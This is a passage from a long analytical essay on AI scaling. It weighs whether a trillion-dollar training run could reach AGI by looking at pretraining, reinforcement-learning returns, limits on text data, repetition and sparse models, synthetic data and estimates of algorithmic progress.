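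The experiment also showed that the assumption of constant accuracy is wrong. Models made more mistakes as the task went on, partly because they had seen their own earlier mistakes. Inserting false answers into the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and larger models were no better at resisting this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected. In a test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it did not write out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100 steps, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

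Scaling lets models complete longer tasks, even where their single steps already look perfect. But the largest gains came from a change in training and from more computation per answer. These gains support the case that compute and better methods together could reach AGI, but they add little to the case for compute alone.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the larger models of 2026

GPT-4.5 was the nearest thing to a public test of pretraining at scale. Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster and training time imply roughly 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute, assuming 16-bit training at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. By Hoffmann's formula, that increase should have removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the loss above the floor. OpenAI's researchers said in a public discussion that the loss had fallen as they predicted, but they released no figures.

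Customers saw less of a difference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025, less than five months after release.

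GPT-5 came out the next month. It was better than GPT-4.5 on most hard tests but used less training compute, according to Epoch AI. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's index of its publications, says this was because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the later training of a smaller model. Another entry calls GPT-5 a major leap over the previous generation on benchmarks, comparable to GPT-4's leap over its predecessor.

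This pair of models shows that the run with the most compute doesn't always produce the best model. It doesn't show that pretraining has stopped working, because OpenAI had two good reasons to spend its compute elsewhere. The first was that it didn't have enough chips. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that pretraining with 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have occupied around half of them for three months. The company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

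Reinforcement learning was also unusually cheap at the time. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead, but that reasoning first had to "catch up to log-linear returns". He meant that developers would spend on reasoning until its easy gains ran out, and then find larger pretraining runs attractive again. This plausibly explains why a company would pause scaling up pretraining, but a company disappointed by its pretraining results would also have reason to offer this explanation.

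Transformer reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite its unusually large pretraining run. Some observers blamed xAI's algorithms, which they thought were behind those of its rivals. If they are right, better algorithms can outweigh an advantage in compute.

In 2026 developers appear to have returned to larger pretrained models. The best-known example is Anthropic's Mythos class. Outsiders guess that Claude versions 4 to 4.6 mostly shared one pretrained model, with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and that Mythos uses a new, much larger one. Anthropic has not published the size or training compute of any of these models.

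| Model | What is public | What outsiders estimate or guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI's largest chat model at release | 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | a launch chart suggesting about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | better test results than GPT-4.5 | less training compute than GPT-4.5 |
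| Mythos class, 2026 | stronger than earlier Claude models | a much larger pretrained model, with no reliable figure for compute |

If the guess about Mythos is right, it counts against the claim that pretraining had reached a dead end in 2025, because Anthropic chose to train a larger model over other uses for its chips and thought the result worth releasing. But Anthropic also improved its other training in the same period, so we can't tell how much of Mythos's success came from its extra size. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in pretraining compute, but no leading developer has published one at this scale.

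### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning by the finished model. Ord argues that, for the same amount of compute, reinforcement learning improves performance much less than longer reasoning does.

His evidence begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, rising with the logarithm of compute. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%, while about 100 times more thinking raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% should take 100 times more thinking or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart that includes o3 fits this fairly well, with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raising the score from about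 26% to 88%.

Developers could afford these increases only because they started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. A second raises it from 110 to 200. A third raises it from 200 to 1,100, so the total grows 5.5-fold for the same gain. If xAI's chart for Grok 4 is accurate, that model was already at the start of the third increase, with reinforcement learning costing as much as pretraining.

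Ord's ratio is discouraging for a trillion-dollar run. It implies that scaling up Grok 4's reinforcement learning 700-fold would improve the model about as much as letting it think 26 times longer, since 26 is roughly the square root of 700. But the developer pays for training once and for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. With hundreds of millions of users, an expensive training run can be cheaper overall.

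The estimate has a weak basis. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, which cover only one contest and one company. Scores between 20% and 80% are also weak evidence of how returns behave on problems that a model almost never solves. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI made a related criticism in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary of his reply, he finds Ord's framing useful but says that data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. An answer that takes too much thinking to be affordable today may be affordable next year.

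Denain's point about cost answers Ord's worry that users will face a lasting burden, but it does not change the shape of the curve. Existing abilities can become cheap while new ones remain expensive to train. Ord also wrote in October 2025 that developers might get one more jump from cheap reinforcement learning and would then be near the end of such gains. Progress over the following year was rapid on ARC-AGI-3 and other tests. Either reinforcement learning became more efficient than his ratio allowed, or the gains came from elsewhere, and the companies have not published enough to tell which.

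### Curves that level off

The largest public study of the question finds that reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They describe the share of unseen problems it solves, R, as

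R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, C is compute and A is the ceiling. M is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, training with ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain, and training with a hundred times M achieves 99%.

The curve predicts well over small increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. That only doubled the compute, and the whole run used about a thousandth as much as Grok 4, after adjusting for the run's faster chips.

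The score at which training levelled off depended on the recipe, and some recipes that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. One improvement changed only the numerical precision of the model's final layer. Two parts of the training software had been calculating slightly different probabilities for the same token, and using more precise numbers reduced the mismatch, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

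This result raises a problem for the earlier rule that separates ordinary progress from new methods. No amount of compute would have reached 61% with the old software, so under that rule a change of number format is a new method. Few critics of scaling would accept that change as the idea they think is missing. We can apparently infer little about the limits of neural networks in general from the limit of one training recipe.

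Each curve also describes a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems. In this study, more compute meant repeating the same roughly 53,000 problems, and the benefit ran out, as one would expect. A developer with a trillion-dollar cluster would add new problems and start from a larger model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, identifies model size as the most effective of the changes Khatri and colleagues tried. A larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

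### Does the training teach anything new?

A model's score may improve because it has learned to solve new problems, or only because it now finds on the first attempt an answer that used to take it fifty. Nesov suspected the second explanation when he forecast a slowdown. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) finds evidence of both.

Researchers trained two small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared each with its original version, allowing one attempt per problem and then up to 1,024. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training instead improved both results, raising the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

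The researchers also sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have used some of those strategies if given more attempts, so this doesn't prove that training created them.

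The results also bear on Amodei's expectation that reinforcement learning will generalise as pretraining did. Training on mathematics improved mathematics in both models, but on many other subjects it helped one model and harmed the other. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks. Even so, a developer can't assume that ten times more training on problems with checkable answers will improve work without checkable answers.

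Cheng and colleagues also compared two scaling formulas, an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They found that how well either predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. No formula for reinforcement learning yet has a track record like that of the pretraining laws, and extending any of these curves over another 700-fold increase in compute would be guesswork.

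### Dividing a trillion-dollar run

Taken at face value, Ord's estimates imply that a developer who already divides training compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning should put most of the next tenfold into a larger pretrained model. He judges that 100 times more pretraining helps about as much as 1,000 times more thinking at inference, which by his other ratio helps about as much as a million times more reinforcement learning.

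The conversion treats pretraining and reinforcement learning as substitutes, but the study by Khatri and colleagues suggests that they work better together, since the larger model learned more from each hour of reinforcement learning. That is another reason to expect pretraining runs to grow again. It also means that Ord, who adds up the separate returns, probably understates what a run that scales both would achieve.

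At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-dollar run devoted entirely to pretraining would need about 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly 70 times as many as Llama 3 used. All the returns to pretraining described here depend on the developer finding that much data of similar quality.

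## Whether there is enough data for a run of this size

Epoch AI's projection for 2030, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, shows how much data a very large pretraining run would want. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so

N = √(2 × 10²⁹ / 120) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 41 trillion parameters would need about 816 trillion tokens. The trillion-dollar run has 1.75 times as much compute but would need only about 1.3 times as much data, or 1,080 trillion tokens, because the data requirement grows with the square root of compute. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two open models from 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

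### How much text people have written

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The estimate starts from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central figures give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

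Much of the text on the public web is no use for training. "Will we run out of data?" estimates that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. That leaves roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion different tokens. The paper then multiplies this by 3 to 5, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Its estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes repetition, so multiplying it by another four passes would count the repetition twice.

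On this estimate, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need 2.7 times the whole stock, and the trillion-dollar run 3.6 times. New writing will help a little, since Epoch AI expected the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training sets to match the stock of public human-written text in 2028, when a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They gave an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. The expected date moves to 2027 if developers save on serving costs by training on five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal.

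The same team's earlier forecast, from 2022, was too pessimistic. It predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on a count of only about 10 trillion tokens. The team later raised its estimate because other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than collections of books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm at first.

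### What repetition adds

The best-known experiments on repetition are by Muennighoff and colleagues, from 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the result: up to about four passes over the same text cost almost nothing compared with using new text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and they end at 40. Muennighoff's formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

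D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, for example, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7U different tokens, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.5U. More passes can't raise this above 16U.

In this formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of small models and found that too many passes make a model worse at predicting new text. They added a penalty to the usual scaling law, which in its simplest form is

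P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. The damage grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its data.

They tested the idea by using different scaling laws to choose a model size and number of passes for the same compute and 500 million unique tokens, then training each model. The ordinary law, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes. Their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), 17.7 against 20.4. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, also cut the penalty by about 70%.

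Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly against models trained on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, which is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need about eight passes over 100 trillion different tokens. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, as the web roughly does, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

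These results don't extend cleanly to a model with 41 trillion parameters. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for how much repetition increases loss, and it predicts that eight passes over 100 trillion tokens would add about 0.06 bits per byte. That is roughly ten times the gap between such a model's loss and the floor in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Taken literally, the repetition formula implies that even a second pass would do more harm than good at this scale, which contradicts their finding that a second pass is nearly as good as new text. One of the two patterns must fail somewhere between 2 billion and 41 trillion parameters, and there is no public experiment near the upper end.

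A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that very large training sets tolerate less repetition than small ones because they already repeat themselves, with many explanations of the same equation in different words. Another replied that more text still helps with rare subjects, which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. The first commenter's worry seems reasonable for common knowledge, but specialised work depends heavily on rare subjects.

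### Why sparse models want more data

The 20-token rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Most recent large models are sparse. They contain many small networks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The compute per token depends only on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that sparser models reach a lower loss at a fixed compute budget. The best ones have more total parameters but fewer active ones, so each token takes less compute and the same budget covers more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in separate runs.

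Nesov estimated from Abnar's charts that a model that uses one in eight of its parameters trains best on about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses one in 32 on about 6 times as many. He applied these ratios to the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had measured as best for its dense Llama 3 model, and got 240 for the sparser design. At that ratio, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need about 2,800 trillion tokens instead of 816 trillion.

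Suppose a developer has 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. Based on Nesov's ratio and the power-based projections of compute given earlier, the 2028 run would call for about 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times that supply, and the 2031 run for about 3,000 trillion, or 15 times.

The developer could make up for a data shortfall by training a larger model and making more passes over the data. In 2031, that might mean nearly four passes and four times as many active parameters as the ideal design, so the model would need about four times as much compute to run on each token.

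Repeating data also harms sparse models more than dense ones. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with up to 1 billion active parameters and 8.5 billion in total. Their smallest dense models could repeat data eight times with little damage, while comparable sparse models began to degrade at four repetitions and fell behind the dense ones at 32. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, kept sparse models ahead even at 64 repetitions, but no remedy worked as well as new data.

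The same experiments suggest that developers could sometimes do better by filtering less. A strict filter kept only 2.4% of a raw web crawl, and training for 32 passes over what remained produced a worse model than a single pass over the unfiltered text. Jha and colleagues think a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

### What a shortage costs

A developer who runs out of text can put the remaining compute into a larger model. Epoch AI calculates that this could match up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off.

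The table uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues to estimate how much of the loss above the floor each of two tenfold increases in compute would remove if the amount of text stayed fixed. The first increase ends at the compute of the trillion-dollar run, and the second ends at ten times that amount.

| Usable text | From 3.5 × 10²⁸ to 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | From 3.5 × 10²⁹ to 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
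|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 34% | 34% |
| 300 trillion tokens | 29% | 18% |
| 100 trillion tokens | 18% | 10% |

With 300 trillion tokens, the trillion-dollar run would do about as well as a run with unlimited text and two-thirds of the compute, which is a modest loss. With 100 trillion, roughly the amount of good text available without repetition, it would do only as well as a run with unlimited text and a fifth of the compute. In either case, the next tenfold increase in compute would be much worse value for money.

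The table leaves out the cost of serving the model. To use all the compute, a model would need about 190 trillion parameters with 300 trillion tokens, or 580 trillion with 100 trillion tokens, compared with 54 trillion under the usual rule. These values are also far outside the range in which the formula was tested. Still, the formula suggests that a shortage of text would make the first trillion-dollar run less valuable but not worthless.

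### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add roughly 400 trillion tokens, and public audio might add another 50 trillion to 100 trillion. With 300 trillion tokens of text, the total is close to the 816 trillion the 2030 run would need.

The figure of 22 tokens is a guess about future software. Some models at the time used 1,024 tokens for a single image, and a larger count would raise the estimated stock of data without adding information. Epoch AI estimates the total stock of all kinds of data at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. It also found too little research to conclude that training on video makes a model better at language or reasoning. Video might help most with the sense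 of physical objects that LeCun thinks language models lack, and much less with legal or financial work.

Private text is just as plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously breach people's privacy. No developer could get all of it anyway, because several competing companies control it.

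Messages people send to AI systems are a smaller source of data but perhaps a more useful one. A long session with a coding agent records failed attempts, corrections and changes of plan, which finished documents leave out. It also shows whether the user accepted the result, although users sometimes accept results that are wrong.

Paying people to write would produce too little text for the cost. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about a tenth of what the 2030 run would need, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. The money would be better spent on small amounts of expert work.

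### Text that models write

Models can already write text in large quantities. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is making the text good enough to train a better model than the one that wrote it.

Epoch AI worked out what this might cost. Suppose the model that writes the text had a tenth of the training compute of the model that will learn from it, and therefore about 3.2 times fewer parameters. Earlier work found that reasoning step by step costs about 10 times as much per answer and improves answers about as much as 10 times more training compute would. If the larger model has N parameters, writing one token for it costs

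2 × (N / 3.2) × 10 ≈ 6.3N FLOP,

and training on that token costs another 6N. A developer who used only text from models would therefore spend about half of the total compute on writing it.

Under the formula behind the table, splitting the trillion-dollar run in this way would leave the model 13% further above the floor than unlimited human text would. That is worse than the 7% from training a larger model on 300 trillion tokens of human text, but much better than the 32% from using only 100 trillion. A developer could also generate only the missing part of the data.

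This calculation assumes that generated text is as good as the same amount of human text. Models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to produce less varied text, although mixing in human text helps. Generated text works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers. For an essay or a business plan, another model has to judge the quality, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

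Better training methods may also reduce the amount of text a model needs. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one, so each pass over the text trains them on a different problem. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two approaches on repeated data and reported that diffusion works better when data are scarce. For later training, where models imitate long worked solutions, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported that repeating examples works better than collecting more. Good examples are the scarce resource at that stage, and a developer can afford to pay experts to write them.

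### Where the compute would go instead

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it needs environments (tasks with software to score them) instead of existing text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely from games it played against itself. Developers need far fewer tasks than tokens, but they can still run out of tasks, and Khatri and colleagues found that repeating the same ones helps less and less.

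Moving compute to reinforcement learning reduces the need for text. If pretraining used half of the compute in a trillion-dollar run, a dense model would still need about 760 trillion tokens. If it used a tenth, the model would need 340 trillion, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the whole stock of human text. A developer could therefore use a trillion-dollar cluster fully without finding more text, as long as reinforcement learning made good use of the other nine-tenths of the compute.

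Training on problems that a program can score is much less certain to improve abilities that no program can score, since Cheng and colleagues found that gains from mathematics training did not reliably carry over to other subjects.

Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. That seems about right for a complete stall, because developers have several partial substitutes for text and strong reasons to pay for them. Uneven progress is more likely. Models could keep improving at programming and mathematics, where they can generate practice problems and check their answers, while improving slowly at negotiation, management and editorial judgement, which they learn mostly from what people have written. AGI, as defined here, requires nearly all of these skills.

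## How much of the progress is due to training compute

AI models improve each year because developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. Aschenbrenner expected algorithms to supply about two of the five orders of magnitude in his forecast. In the log-uniform calculation above, algorithmic progress of 3x a year raised the chance that a trillion-dollar run is enough for AGI from 30% to 56%. But published estimates of the rate range from less than 2x to 60x a year. Recent experiments also suggest that part of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs.

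### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a later method needs to reach the same score. If a method from 2020 needs 27 times as much compute as one from 2023, algorithms have improved 27-fold in three years, or threefold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from over 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

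N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

Here N is the number of parameters, Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year and a is the yearly rate of improvement. Data has a similar term with its own rate. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

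Those results measured how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Their model of progress is roughly

S = k × ln C + b

where S is a model's score, C is its training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the older method would have needed e^(Δb/k) times as much compute to keep up. Their main estimate is 6x a year.

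A simpler approach is to pick a score and measure how fast the minimum compute used to reach it falls. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The resulting paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), gives a median fall of 16x a year across scores, and nearly 60x if scores with better data get more weight.

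Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Unlike most of the others, this guess is meant to cover all training, including reinforcement learning. The last column below shows the share of growth in effective compute that would come from training compute if training compute grew 5x a year. The shares are based on logarithms, so a tenfold gain from either source counts the same.

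| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Range | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with later data | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6x | 2x to 50x | 47% |
| Epoch AI's guess | about 10x | 2x to 50x | 41% |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 2x to 200x for its overall view | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted | 60x | as above | 28% |

### Why the estimates disagree

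Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figures measure how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best one available. A trillion-dollar run would have no stronger model to copy, so its developer should expect slower progress than MIRI measured.

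Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend enormously on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, or 3x a year, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early methods can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. At a hard score, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress appears to come from better algorithms.

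The data are thin as well. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of k came from just 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. MIRI's method is sensitive to outliers. At one score it gives a rate of 30,000x a year, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 with much less compute about a week after Grok 3 came out, even though nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. A commenter objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. Removing both lowered the weighted figure to 44x but left the median at 16x.

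One comparison in the same post is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, from the same developer, and used about a tenth of the training compute. The two were close in ability before their later training, and the newer one was clearly better after it. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to 40x a year. But this is only one pair of small models, and the newer one writes out long reasoning before answering, which reduces the training compute needed but increases the compute used for each answer.

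*Algorithmic progress in language models* also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or far too low.

Some of the estimates seem to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three halving times: 8 months from Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, 6 months from a guess by Amodei, and 7.5 months from the falling price of using finished models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price of using a model can fall while the cost of training it stays the same.

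A reasonable reading of these estimates is 3x to 10x a year for frontier training, though the evidence for any particular number in that range is poor. At those rates, compute would account for roughly 40% to 60% of recent growth in effective compute.

### Better data

If algorithms became 10x as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe if "algorithms" means only the design of the network and the way it trains, because the two models' designs are fairly similar.

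Better data is probably part of the explanation. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thinks algorithms had begun to contribute more by then, especially through reinforcement learning. Developers used to train models on nearly raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, choose the mix of subjects, and add text that models have written for training.

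*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel published with a co-author in September 2026, tested this directly. It took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes was worth 3.7 times as much. Together they gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x in all. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so the benefits of better data and better recipes seem to partly overlap.

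Progress at the frontier may well be faster, because the experiment covered only public methods, left out generated text and reinforcement learning, and used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute. But the result for data may not carry over to larger models. A small model can't store much, so it gains a lot from carefully selected data, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier dataset.

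If most of the gain comes from data, algorithmic progress could slow for the reasons given in the previous section. Most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can't keep yielding better data indefinitely.

### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the estimate of 3x a year, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

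Most of the changes gave a gain of less than 2x each. Together they gave 7.9x, including the move to the transformer from the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and sparse models brings the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The loss above the floor fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is training compute. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with compute. The improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope.

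They extended these curves to about 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that matter more at larger scale: the transformer, and increasing data as fast as parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised.

The total is very uncertain, because the experiments took three days on eight chips and the projection extends them by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485x to 36,000x, and a less careful way of projecting gives a much wider range. The two changes still account for most of the gain in every version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study may understate their share, since it treats sparse models as a constant 2x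 gain. Other researchers have found that sparse models give gains of 7x to 20x, and that these gains also grow with compute.

### Compute or ideas?

A growing advantage makes it impossible to divide progress cleanly between compute and ideas. The table uses the measured curves for LSTMs and transformers. One unit of compute is the amount a transformer needs to get within 3.4 of the loss floor.

| Loss above the floor | Compute for a transformer | Compute for an LSTM | Transformer's advantage |
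|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1 unit | 7.9 units | 7.9x |
| 2.5 | 27 units | about 780 units | 29x |

Suppose a developer trains an LSTM on 7.9 units of compute and later trains a transformer on 27, or 3.4 times as much. The loss above the floor falls from 3.4 to 2.5. How much of that drop is due to the better algorithm?

An LSTM would have needed 780 units of compute to match the new model, 99 times what the developer started with. The developer's increase in compute accounts for 3.4x of that, which leaves 29x for the transformer. But a transformer could have matched the old model with 1 unit, so the improvement was also equivalent to a 27-fold increase in a transformer's compute. Dividing that by the same 3.4x leaves only 7.9x for the transformer. Both calculations are correct. The transformer's contribution is nearly four times as large in the first because its advantage over the LSTM grew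 with compute.

Now suppose the developer has the transformer, makes no further algorithmic improvements, and increases training compute from 1 unit to 27. Anyone comparing its models with LSTMs would see efficiency rise from 7.9x to 29x and might report rapid algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with sparse transformers trained on more compute each year. The sparse transformers' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers because the study assumes a constant gain over them.

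The 56% chance calculated earlier assumes that algorithms will improve 3x a year on the methods of 2025. If much of the historical 3x came from the transformer's growing advantage over its predecessors, today's scaling curves already include that part, and counting it again would exaggerate what the run could do. If algorithms improve 2x a year instead, the chance falls to 46%.

But scale can't explain all of the progress either. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Gundlach's study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

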